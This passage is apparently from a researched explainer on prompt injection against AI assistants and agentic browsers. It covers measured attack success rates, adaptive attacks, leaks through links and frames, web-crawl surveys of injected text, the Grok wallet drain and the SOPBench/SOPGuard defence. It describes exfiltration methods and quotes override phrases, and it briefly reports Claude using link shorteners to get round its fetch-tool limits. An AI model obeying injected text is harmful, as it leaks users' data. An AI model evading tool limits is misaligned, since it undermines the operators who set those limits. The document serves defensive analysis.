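Anthropic calculated the rates as a share of all attacks. The share of environments where at least one of the 100 attempts succeeded would be higher, unless all the successes were in a few environments.

The success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports from the model's system card, the document in which a company describes its tests of a new model, that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, which is much closer to how an agentic browser works, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had risen to 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with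 them.

Anthropic's later results are better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* quotes a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios from the Opus 5 system card. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, with 15 attempts, the rate was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. (Anthropic released a newer model, Fable 5.2, in November.)

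That no attack succeeded is impressive, but 129 scenarios is a small sample. If the scenarios were independent trials, a true success rate of 2.3 per cent would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Comparing the result with the 1.4 per cent for Opus 4.5 would also require knowing how many tries the attacker had in each scenario and whether the attacker could learn from them.

### A low rate and many attempts

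Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. The probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The attacker therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95 per cent chance in 300.

Repeated prompt injection attempts are rarely independent of each other. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for that model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, which can be compared with the results expected if attempts were independent.

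| Attempts | Measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate falls behind because some tasks are much harder to attack than others, and repeating the attack doesn't help much with the hard ones. In an extreme case, an average of 1 per cent could mean that the attack always works in one situation out of a hundred and never in the other 99. An attacker who made a hundred attempts in a randomly chosen situation would then still have only a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at all.

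For a comment on a busy page, the expected number of victims is probably more important than the chance of at least one success, and calculating it does not require assuming that the attempts are independent. If 10,000 people ask their assistants to summarise a thread, and a single injected comment works 1 per cent of the time, the expected number of leaks is 100.

Attempts can also stop being independent because the attacker learns from each failure, which improves his chances. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked published defences in this way and got past them. The title refers to the fact that a developer has to settle on a defence first, and the attacker can then study it and write text to get past it. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the finding, a defence that stops a fixed list of texts may fail against someone who can revise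 them.

They tested this on seven models, with 1,024 tasks and up to 64 attempts at each task. The first attempt used the benchmark's injected text unchanged. When an attempt failed, one model examined what the agent had done and another rewrote the text. The table shows results for four of the seven models, with the independence calculation added for comparison.

| Model | Original text | After up to 64 attempts | If 64 attempts were independent | Adapted, where the goal was to change something |
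|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 73% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 27% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 85% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 31% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 resisted the original texts better than Sonnet 5, but once the attacker could revise them, attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 more than twice as often as against Sonnet 5. A test with only fixed texts would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. The last column covers attacks that had to change the state of an application rather than the agent's answer. These succeeded less often against every model, and 8 per cent of them succeeded against Sonnet 5.

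The models ran as agents in a test environment, without the other safeguards of a finished product, and the adaptive test did not include GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5. The attacker also saw more of the agent's behaviour than a stranger could see of someone else's assistant, but a stranger can install the same product and practise on his own account. David C sees this practice as a chance to detect attackers early, because an attacker who has to refine his text will usually cause failed actions first, and a vendor that logs them may notice him.

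### Checks on addresses

The defences above try to keep the model from obeying a stranger's instructions. Restricting the addresses that an assistant may open is meant to prevent a leak even if the model obeys, by removing the third of Willison's conditions, a way to send data out. By late January 2026, OpenAI let ChatGPT open an address automatically only if that exact address was already in its index of the public web. This rule is meant to block addresses that could contain a secret, rather than sites that are untrustworthy, as the 2025 check did. An address built from a secret should not be in any public index.

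The drawback is that the assistant also has to refuse, or ask the user about, legitimate addresses that are new or private, such as a link to a shared document or a booking page created for one customer.

Spelling out data with fixed links could still work, because those links can all be public. A choice among N addresses carries log₂ N bits, so each request to one of 26 pages carries 4.7 bits. A century has about 36,500 possible birth dates, so sending one takes 15.2 bits, which would require four requests with 26 pages or two with 2,000. The pages would first have to enter the index, and a limit on how many a model may open in one conversation would make long messages impractical. But the check alone cannot stop the leak entirely while the model chooses which pages to open.

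A permitted address can also lead to a forbidden one. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using link-shortening services to get round limits in its page-fetching tool. The check has to follow every redirection and cover every part of the product, and a gap in either may be why it failed against Yang and colleagues.

Address checks are weakest when data leaves through a site the user needs. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), citing Anthropic's developer documentation, explains that permission to connect to a destination covers everything an agent might do there. In the Comet attack, the user had sent the assistant to Reddit, and the assistant leaked the password in a reply there.

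### Modes with less access

OpenAI's logged-out mode lets Atlas's agent browse without the user's account credentials. This removes much of the first condition, access to private data. An agent that follows instructions in a comment and opens Gmail in this mode will reach a login page. OpenAI recommends the mode for any task that doesn't require an account. For other tasks, it recommends signing in only to the sites the task needs.

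The drawback of this mode is that many people want an agentic browser precisely for work in their accounts. Signing in to just one site still leaves that site exposed. The mode cannot protect what the user types into the conversation or what the assistant already has in its context. While it is optional, it protects only people who think to switch it on before they reach a hostile page.

A vendor could instead cut off live browsing and let the assistant read only stored copies of pages. The assistant could then not leak data by loading images or opening links, because an attacker's server would receive no request. The vendor would also have to turn off any other tool that can send data, such as a mail connection. The user would get older information and no help with forms. The stored copy may well include the stranger's comment, which could still distort the answer.

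David C quotes a simple rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an assistant that had just read a stranger's comment could do only what the stranger could do, which excludes opening the user's mail. The rule is stricter than logged-out mode because it takes effect without the user's remembering it. It would also interrupt many useful tasks, since nearly every page contains something that a stranger wrote. (Researchers in 2026 worked on finer rules about which sites an assistant may combine.)

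### Asking the user

Atlas's agent is supposed to ask for confirmation before it completes a purchase, sends an email or takes a similarly consequential action. Fortune (2025) describes a related feature, Watch Mode, which is meant to keep users aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites. Both involve the user at the point where data would leave. The assistant may already have read a stranger's comment and the user's private data, but nothing leaves until the user agrees.

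For this to work, the product has to recognise that an action is consequential, which Operator failed to do with Rehberger's text box. The user also has to understand what she is approving. If she had asked for an out-of-office reply, she would notice something was wrong when the agent asked to send the chief executive a letter of resignation. But a request to open a link with a few letters in it looks like the agent's routine actions. Background tasks are harder still, because they have to either wait for her approval or go ahead without it.

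Habit is the main weakness of asking users to confirm actions. Someone who has approved fifty harmless requests will probably approve the next without reading it, and Invariant Labs had already seen users of Claude Desktop choose "always allow". According to Exame, Anthropic acknowledges that constant requests in its coding tool tire people and make them pay less attention to what they authorise. Its remedy is to fix in advance which files and network destinations the agent can reach, so that it asks less often. Confirmation works best as a supplement to limits that apply whatever the user approves, because people are more likely to read requests when they are rare.

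OpenAI also asks users to give narrow instructions and to avoid requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". This is sensible, because a broad request makes an attacker's instructions look like part of the task. But it makes users responsible for some of the defence, although they bought the product to reduce their workload. In the resignation example, the user's request was also already narrow.

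### Reducing the risk or blocking the product

Vendors do not claim that any of these measures is enough alone. OpenAI lists monitoring, link checks, isolated environments and user controls as overlapping protections. It argues that if each layer makes attacks more expensive and less reliable, fewer people will attempt them, and the risk may fall to a level that users accept, as they do with online fraud. This argument has some merit, because an attack through a comment has to get past the classifier, the model, the address check and perhaps the user, and the measured success rates of attacks on browser use have fallen a long way. However, Anthropic still treats a 1 per cent success rate as a meaningful risk, PYMNTS reports.

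The weak point in this argument is that the layers can fail together. If an injected text had a 10 per cent chance of passing each of three independent layers, it would pass all three about once in a thousand attempts. But an attacker who tunes the wording against the whole product is looking for text that passes every layer. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) makes a related objection, that detection makes a successful attack less likely but does not eliminate this type of attack, and that even very small failure rates are unacceptable when an agent can reach email or a bank.

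By December 2025, analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts of the advisory firm Gartner had written that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", in a report quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists their reasons, which include prompt injection, agents that make expensive mistakes in company purchases, browsers that give credentials to phishing sites, and employees who have the browser complete their security training for them. The analysts also objected that the default settings put convenience ahead of security.

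Gartner's advice was less absolute than the headline of Briefly's *Block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future*. According to Briefly, Gartner told organisations to assess the AI service behind a browser, since the sidebar may send that service open tabs and browsing history. Organisations that approved the service should teach staff to keep highly sensitive data off the screen while using it, and those that judged it too risky should block installation.

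Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) accepts much of this diagnosis but calls the ban futile because the technology has already spread throughout companies. Employees may find ways round a ban, and an unapproved browser on a private laptop is harder to supervise than an approved one with the agent switched off. But the difficulty of enforcing a ban doesn't make the browsers safer. A company that can control what its staff install could reasonably follow Gartner's advice on machines that handle payroll or customer records, and on other machines allow an assistant without logins.

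Customers also need to be able to obtain evidence for the kind of assessment Gartner recommends. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (February 2026), a survey of deployed agents, found no safety evaluation specific to Comet as an agent and no third-party testing. Trail of Bits published an account of its Comet audit that same month, ten months after the tests. Until then, companies deciding whether to allow the browser did not have the audit's findings.

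## Early 2026: what searches of the public web found

Laboratory success rates measure how often an attack works once an assistant has read the injected text, but not how often assistants come across such text in ordinary use. In March and April 2026, three groups published the results of searches of the public web for instructions addressed to AI models.

### Half of the October crawl

Khodayari and colleagues made the most thorough search. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a monthly public archive of web pages. That was 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Their program looked for all the phrases on their list in a single pass, because checking thousands of phrases one by one would have taken far too long.

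The program found 27,860 matches in the crawl. To tell real injections from articles about injection, the researchers grouped matches with the same phrase, surrounding words and position on the page, and labelled many of them a group at a time. Two people split the labelling, and the team cross-checked a sample of each person's labels. The team confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Another 3,312 came from Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. These add variety but can't help show how common injections are, because the researchers searched the two services only for pages that contained one of the phrases.

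The researchers accepted just over half of the 15,387 as real without reviewing them individually, because the matches were in headers, the technical lines a web server sends before the page itself. That seems reasonable, since such a phrase is unlikely to get into a header by accident. But a commenter cannot write in a site's headers, and an assistant that receives only the page's text or a screenshot never gets them, so this half of the total has almost no bearing on leaks through comments.

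For the crawl, the researchers also worked out who had written each injection.

| Who wrote it | Injections | Share | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site operators | 9,731 | 80.6% | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors of hosted listings, such as job adverts | 2,124 | 17.6% | 2,058 | 25 |
| Commenters and posters | 220 | 1.8% | 127 | 81 |

An operator can put the same line on every page of a site with one settings change, so the 9,731 may reflect fewer than two hundred decisions. The comments are more scattered, averaging fewer than three per host. That looks more like many people acting separately than a campaign, and Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination in their data.

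### What the texts ask for

Most of the injected text was meant to disrupt AI models or keep them away. The table covers all 15,387 injections. Its rows add up to more than that because an injection can serve several purposes.

| Aim | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil the model's output or disrupt the system | 8,894 | 58% |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
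| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 20% |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a page, product or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Obtain data | 13 | 0.08% |

People mostly copied one another's texts. After the researchers grouped texts that differed by only a few words, 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the total. The most common template, which asks for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times.

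Nine of the 13 requests for data were for the developer's standing instructions, which normally reveal nothing about the user. The other four were for secrets such as the keys that programs use as passwords. One text asked the model to email a complete copy of its prompt data and a limerick about cheese. If a model had obeyed, the email might have included the user's conversation, so this joke is among the closest texts in the collection to the leaks that researchers have demonstrated. Even if commenters wrote all 13, at least 94 per cent of the injections in comments had some other aim.

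Some injections in another row of the table work more like those leaks. Site operators use 598 injections as traps, which tell a visiting agent to contact an outside address or do something else that reveals that it is an AI. One tells the agent to send the name of its model and the sum of two numbers. This doesn't harm any user, but an assistant that obeys has opened a stranger's address with information attached, which is also the last step of a leak.

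Khodayari and colleagues' 5,200 summarising runs on 13 models, described earlier, also measured how often models obeyed such injections. The rate reached 8 per cent for the smallest models when they read plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, it was 0.2 to 1.1 per cent across all the models. Size made less difference above the smallest group. Two models whose makers don't publish their size followed the injection in 5 of 800 runs and pointed it out in a quarter of the 800.

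These rates probably understate how often a model follows injected text that reaches it. The plain-text version of a page leaves out the headers, so if any of the 100 sampled texts came from headers, models given that version could not have followed them. The test shows that real injected text sometimes changes a summary. Because the models had no mailbox or tools, it cannot show whether an assistant would also send anything out.

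### Google's search and Unit 42's cases

*AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) describes Google's search of several monthly editions of the same archive. Analysts picked out pages with well-known injection phrases, used Google's Gemini model to assess whether the suspicious text fit the page's subject, and had people review the pages Gemini flagged. Khodayari and colleagues had ruled out using a model for their search, mainly because of the cost, and they warn that a language model used as a detector may itself be manipulated by the text it inspects. Human review reduces that risk for the pages Gemini flagged, but not for any it wrongly cleared.

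Google sorted most of its finds into six categories: pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion in search results, deterrence of AI agents, data theft, and destruction. The categories are not sharply separated. A site owner who asks AI models to add context to their summaries is helping readers, but the same kind of request could add a falsehood. One of the deterrents sent AI visitors to a page that streams endless text. The analysts found only a few attempts at data theft, which were cruder than the rest. The example they show was a website author's experiment. The analysts saw no significant use of the leak techniques that researchers published in 2025.

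Google found 32 per cent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also does not say whether it adjusted for the size of each edition, which ranges from 2 to 3 billion pages. The increase suggests growing interest, but it is too little evidence to predict that cases will triple in a year, as they would at that pace.

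*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), from Unit 42, uses different data, collected by Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. It describes 13 cases, and in all of them the injected text belonged to the site itself. The most elaborate was a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, some in zero-size letters and others in several languages. The scammers had also made up the comments in the page's comment section to convince human buyers.

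Other sites tried to make an agent pay for running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. In one case aimed at data, a visible notice at the foot of a personal website was addressed to AI models working for companies. Unit 42 interpreted the notice as an attempt to extract a company's contact list.

Unit 42 concludes that attackers are now using the technique, not just discussing it. Its evidence supports this if "using" means putting the text online. It knows of no confirmed case in which such a page fooled a working ad reviewer, and the most common category it found, at 28.6 per cent, was text meant to make a model produce irrelevant output.

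Visible text was also far more common in Unit 42's findings, making up 37.8 per cent of the delivery methods it recorded. Only about 5 per cent of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in the body of pages were visible. The gap is hard to interpret because the two groups started from different collections of sites and Unit 42 doesn't say how it judged visibility. On these figures, a product designed only to catch hidden text might miss about 5 to 38 per cent of injections, leaving aside any added in comments.

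The reports also overlap. Khodayari and colleagues and Unit 42 both include the same request to print the word "cabbage" five million times. The running-shoe site appears again in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July by Zscaler, another company that sells security products. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten code projects, each linked to a similar site.

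One of those sites imitated the manual for a programming library that doesn't exist. In hidden text, the attacker told AI coding agents that they could clear an error by buying a $3 licence, and made the same offer to human programmers on the visible page. Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit and tested it with 26 models, 4 of which paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had also received real payments, but these were for larger amounts, so Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier schemes. Still, unlike the jokes and experiments in the crawl, the ten sites were an attempt to make money.

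Forcepoint, another security company, published ten injected texts from live sites in the same week as Google's study, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Some were written to commit fraud or steal keys. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani says the damage depends on what the AI is allowed to do, and that "a browser AI that can only summarize is low-risk". This is right if the product can do nothing else. Tenable's attack through a blog comment also began with a summary, but private data leaked because the chat window could load images.

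### A post that emptied a wallet

On 4 May 2026, a post on the social network X cost somebody money. The incident involved two automated accounts, Grok and Bankrbot. Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people's posts in public. Bankrbot carries out cryptocurrency transactions that people request by tagging it in a post. Bankr, the service behind Bankrbot, gives a wallet to every X account that deals with it, including Grok's.

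According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, an attacker sent Grok a message in Morse code. Grok decoded it and posted the result, which tagged Bankrbot with an instruction to send three billion DRB tokens to the attacker. Bankrbot treated Grok's reply as an order and sent the tokens. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts their value at about $174,000, and OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000. AMBCrypto cites reports that the attacker returned 80 to 88 per cent of the money, though no official statement had confirmed this.

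Grok's account controlled the wallet, so the attacker only needed Grok to post the order. As in Tenable's attack on ChatGPT, one model passed on a stranger's words and the next system accepted them because of their apparent source. A simple rule against transfers triggered by Grok's replies would have stopped the attack. The security firm Zealynx reports that Bankr's founder confirmed that an earlier version of Bankrbot had this rule, and that it was gone before launch.

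This attack caused a real loss through a real post, but it differs from the leak in the Reddit thread in two ways. The attacker wrote to Grok directly instead of waiting for a reader to ask for a summary, and he took tokens rather than private data. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists holders of the token among those allegedly harmed. None of the 2026 searches found a report of someone losing private data to a comment on a page they had asked an assistant to read.

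But such a case would be much harder to notice. Anybody can look up a cryptocurrency transfer in a public ledger, and Bankrbot also announced this one. If an assistant sends the subject line of an email to a stranger's server, the only record may be in that server's log, and the user still has the email. Lists of known incidents will therefore include more thefts of money than of email, whatever the true proportions are.

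### What the searches missed

The largest gap is social media. Google says that Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawlers, which excludes most of LinkedIn, Facebook and X. It also says that people have observed prompt injections on social media and that it is reserving them for a separate study, which it does not appear to have published yet. Khodayari and colleagues report the same limitation, and because both groups used the same archive, their agreement is not evidence about the missing sites. Those sites hold a large part of what strangers write to one another online. An assistant with a user's logins can also see things there that a crawler cannot, such as the user's private messages.

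A crawl also misses comments that were deleted before it reached the page. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of their pages and found that 66 per cent of those with a copy from a year earlier already contained an injection. They take this as a sign that injections last, but they started from pages where the text was still present in October 2025, so their sample excluded any injection removed before then. A later check found that about 34 per cent of the injections in the visible structure of pages were gone by January 2026, often because a listing had expired or somebody had removed the content.

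A site can also show its injected text only to AI visitors, as the sites for Tenable's invented research team and the fake coffee shop did. An ordinary crawler gets a harmless page and misses the attack. Commenters can't do this because they don't control the server, so the attacks missed this way are mostly by people who run their own sites.

The phrase lists matter more for comments. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 per cent of the injections they found try to override the model's task directly, and they advise defenders to look for such overrides first. The advice may be sound, but the percentage is high largely because many of the phrases they searched for were variations on "ignore previous instructions". The search would probably have missed polite requests, comments in other languages, and the most successful wording from Yang and colleagues' ChatGPT experiments, which does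 not tell the model to ignore anything.

Attacks are just as hard to count on GitHub, where users contribute almost all the content. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (November 2026) looks for hidden text addressed to AI in GitHub's issues, comments and proposed code changes. Some projects use such text to coordinate their own agents, so the study has to separate attacks from harmless uses. The study also leaves out instructions written in plain view, such as the issue that exposed the Pacman project owner's private data.

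### One page in nine million

The figures for comments invite a simple calculation. Khodayari and colleagues found injected comments or posts on 127 pages out of 1.2 billion:

127 ÷ 1,200,000,000 ≈ 0.0000001

That is about one page in 9.4 million. An assistant that opened 100 randomly chosen pages a day would take more than 250 years on average to open one, and the text would most likely be an instruction to produce random numbers or do something else pointless.

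But people do not open pages at random, and an attacker doesn't choose a page at random either. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that he puts one comment on a page that 100,000 people ask their assistants to summarise, and that it works 1 per cent of the time:

100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000

The expected result is 1,000 leaks. This attack would raise the number of affected pages in a count like the one above from 127 to 128. If the same 100,000 summaries had covered random pages from the crawl, the expected number of leaks at the same success rate would have been about 0.0001.

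No study measured the numbers in the second case. An audience of 100,000 assistant users is large for one page, and a moderator might delete the comment after the first hundred readers. The 1 per cent may be too high for a well-defended product, or too low for a text an attacker has tuned against a weak one. The calculation shows only that the harm depends on how many assistants read a page, and a share of all pages doesn't measure that.

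Khodayari and colleagues compared the injections they found with a ranking of popular sites. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites, whatever the subject, and the rate rose sharply among sites ranked below 100,000. This is mildly reassuring, because the injected text they could detect was mostly not on the most visited sites. But many of the largest sites are social networks, which the crawl mostly leaves out.

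### Experiments, or attackers without a reason

One reading of these searches is that the threat is still mostly experimental. Most people who write injected text are site owners who dislike AI crawlers, want better reviews or enjoy a joke. Hardly any want data, and those who do tend to ask for it bluntly. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that injection in web pages is "not yet a dominant threat", although they think it is common enough to deserve attention. On this reading, demonstrations like Brave's and Tenable's show what a skilled researcher can do with a few weeks and a particular product, which is far from what an ordinary user encounters.

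The other reading is that attackers have not yet had a reason to invest. Google's analysts argue that criminals weigh costs against benefits, and that injection used to be difficult to carry out and often unrewarding, because even an AI system that obeyed was often too unreliable to complete the harmful task. Both conditions are changing. Agents are becoming more capable, and attackers can use agents of their own to prepare attacks cheaply. Google therefore expects attempts to become more common and more sophisticated. (It also sells an assistant and has an interest in presenting the danger as one it is prepared for.)

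Most of the evidence fits both readings, but the scarcity of serious attempts favours the second. If assistants' defences were what kept data safe, we would expect the searches to find many serious attempts that failed. Instead they found very few serious attempts, even though detailed descriptions of working attacks had been public for months. The low counts are therefore mainly evidence of how many people have tried, and only weak evidence of how many would succeed. Where attackers did make an effort, success would pay directly, which also supports the second reading. Google found promotional injections that seemed to come from automated marketing software, Zscaler found ten linked sites asking for payments, and the Grok attacker went after a wallet.

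Private data earns a thief money less directly, since the thief still has to find a use or a buyer for it. An attack through a comment also works only on readers who use a vulnerable assistant and are logged in to something worth stealing, while an ordinary phishing email can be sent to anyone. These limits probably explain much of attackers' lack of interest so far. That explanation would no longer hold if agentic browsers became common enough for a busy thread to have thousands of vulnerable readers, and no one could predict that change from the 2025 counts.

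## 2026: measuring and rebuilding the separation between sites

The low counts on the public web don't show whether a browser would stop a serious attempt to steal data through an assistant. In 2026 several research groups tested how well agentic browsers keep one site's data away from another, and proposed ways to restore the separation that assistants had weakened.

### Theft across a frame

Roesner and Kohlbrenner built test pages that displayed a page from another domain in a frame, and asked the assistants of seven agentic browsers about them. Four of the assistants read both the outer page and the framed one, although a script on either page could not have read the other.

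A theft also requires the assistant to obey the attacker and to send the data out by typing it into a page. The researchers tested obedience in a deliberately easy case, where the user told the assistant to follow the page's instructions.

| Assistant | Reads frames from other origins | Types into pages | Obeyed the test page |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, since late January 2026 | No |
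| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No, but reads other tabs | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Gemini, Claude and Comet could have typed what was requested on the page, but their models refused, and better wording might overcome such a refusal. Firefox is safer because, when the user clicks its summary button, it sends the model the text of the outer page without the frames, so injected text in a frame never reaches the model.

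Roesner and Kohlbrenner succeeded in stealing data on Atlas in both directions between an outer page and a page framed inside it. In one version, the attacker owns the outer page, and the assistant copies the framed page into the attacker's self-submitting form. This would rarely work against a real site that holds secrets, because the site has to allow the framing and the browser has to send the user's login cookies to the frame.

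In the other version, the attacker controls only the frame, such as an advertisement on a webmail page. The mail is on the page around it, where the user is already logged in, so the restrictions on framing don't protect her. The attacker also doesn't have to lure her anywhere, because she is already reading her mail when she asks the assistant for help with it.

The stolen text could include things the user had typed but not sent. Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome both read passwords in fields where the screen showed only dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own scripts inside a page or a frame from another origin. A script in a bank's page can do most of what the bank's own scripts can. The researchers used this ability to change a background colour. They also used it to demonstrate how one site could forge the user's actions on another, though without a working injection.

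Some assistants also mixed information from different sites in their memory. The test pages named animals that a fictional Alice liked. Near the end of the experiments, Comet listed seven of them, gathered from earlier conversations and pages. In the same way, an assistant could repeat a false bank telephone number from a phishing site long after the user had closed the site.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave the vendors more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic had not replied when the paper appeared. The paper also lists Perplexity among those that had not replied, but the University of Washington, where both researchers work, says Perplexity declined the report.

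Roesner and Kohlbrenner reported a design fault that would turn any successful injection into a theft from another site, and OpenAI had said in December that it did not expect to eliminate injections. OpenAI's reason would be fair if the theft had needed a user to tell Atlas to obey the page, since few victims would do that. A vendor that waits for a complete attack before examining such a design fault will probably block only the wording used in that attack.

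The paper recommends that people avoid agentic browsers for now. In an online FAQ from April, Roesner and Kohlbrenner give slightly milder advice, urging caution, especially with Claude for Chrome.

### From a private page to a public one

Frames show two sites on the screen at the same time. More often, an assistant visits one site after another and keeps what it read. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues published SOPBench, a benchmark built around this situation.

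Each run starts on a source page with made-up private data, such as an airline account. The user gives the assistant a task that involves this data, which then stays in its context. The user then takes the assistant to a sink page modelled on Reddit, X, GitHub, Discord or Google Forms and gives it a harmless task, such as replying to a post. That page contains an injected request for the private data. A run counts as a violation only if the assistant writes exactly the data requested, so partial leaks don't count.

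An attacker on Reddit can only add a post or a comment, while an attacker on Google Forms owns the form and controls everything in it. The table shows the published rates for injected text that the researchers wrote by hand, averaged over all ten kinds of source page.

| Browser and model | Runs per sink | Reddit | Google Forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserOS, GPT-5.4 | 1,000 | 20% | 98% |
| BrowserOS, o3 | 1,000 | 56% | 98% |
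| Comet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 60% | 93% |
| Comet, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 67% | 100% |
| Atlas, GPT-5.5 | 30 | 67% | 97% |

The last two columns differ in the task as well as in who owns the page, so the gap between them can't be attributed to ownership alone. The user has asked the assistant to fill in a form's empty fields, so typing personal details looks like part of the job, whereas a booking reference looks out of place in a Reddit comment. Results for BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, give some support to this explanation. Replacing o3 with GPT-5.4 cut its rate on Reddit by almost two thirds but made no difference on forms. To separate the two causes, the benchmark would need a Reddit-style page that the attacker owned, or a form where the attacker controlled only one line.

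In a second set of tests, one model repeatedly rewrote the injected text while another scored each attempt and explained why it had failed. Against BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, this raised the attack's average success rate on Reddit from 20 per cent to just over half. The researchers did not try this on Comet or Atlas, which they had to operate by hand.

Manual operation is also why those two products had only three runs for each pair of source and sink. Atlas leaked in 20 of its 30 Reddit runs. If we treat the runs as independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 49 to 81 per cent. Three runs are too few to give a useful estimate for a single pair, such as email to Reddit, where two of the three leaked.

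GPT-5.4 generated most of the pages, which may be simpler than real ones. The researchers checked this by running BrowserOS on saved copies of real pages for a few pairs. Using GPT-5.4, BrowserOS leaked data from email, insurance and airline pages to X in an average of 53 per cent of runs, compared with 43 per cent on the synthetic versions. The synthetic pages therefore don't seem to have inflated the rates, at least for X.

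A more serious limit is that SOPBench always puts the injected text where the assistant will read it. If the user wants to reply to a particular comment, the injected text is in that comment. On a real thread, a stranger has to guess which text the assistant will read. The private data is also already in the assistant's context, whereas the assistant in the Comet attack had to fetch the password first. The rates therefore cover only the stage of a leak that begins once the assistant has both the injected text and the private data.

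Wang and colleagues also tested five detectors on the attacks, and none kept both misses and false alarms low. The original version of Perplexity's BrowseSafe missed 61 per cent of the attacked Reddit pages and flagged 35 per cent of clean ones. WebSentinel missed none but flagged 27 per cent of clean pages. Perplexity's newer classifier did far better on the company's own test, but nobody has reported its results on SOPBench.

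Finally, the researchers removed the injected text. When the private page was in a frame on the sink page and the user asked BrowserOS to write a summary of the whole page in a text box, it copied the private data every time. Whether this is a violation is debatable, since the user asked for the whole page. When the assistant visited the two pages in turn, it copied none of the private data.

### Labels that follow the data

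An ordinary browser can enforce the same-origin policy because it tracks which origin each piece of data belongs to. An assistant's context has no labels recording this. Suppose a user asks her assistant to look up a flight on her airline's site and then reply to a travel question on Reddit, where a comment tells the assistant to include her booking reference. Nothing in the context marks the reference as data from the airline's site. Wang and colleagues' defence, SOPGuard, adds the missing origin labels.

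1. When the assistant reads the airline's page, SOPGuard stores a copy of the text with the page's origin as a label. It keeps these records in a separate database, so the conversation looks the same as before.
2. The assistant tells the user that her flight leaves on Friday, and gives the booking reference. This sentence is new, so it has no label yet. SOPGuard asks the model which stored items the sentence came from and gives it their labels. Text based on the airline's page and a hotel's page would get both.
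3. On Reddit, the assistant is about to type a reply with the booking reference in it. SOPGuard looks up the labels of that text before the browser types anything. If the set contains any origin other than Reddit's, SOPGuard stops the action.
4. A pop-up tells the user that the assistant wants to write data from the airline's origin into Reddit's. The browser types the reply only if she approves.

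The second step prevents excessive warnings. A simpler design would label everything the assistant writes with every origin it has visited. It would miss fewer leaks, but a user who had checked a flight in the morning would get a warning for every comment she posted that day.

Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard into BrowserOS, and the violation rate on their benchmark fell to 0.00, with and without injected text. The benchmark does not count a write as a violation if it waits for the user's approval, so the result means that SOPGuard interrupted the leaks, but the user could still approve them. Scores on ordinary tasks did not change measurably. Tasks took 2.07 to 5.79 per cent longer, and the extra calls to the model cost money.

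### Where labels can fail

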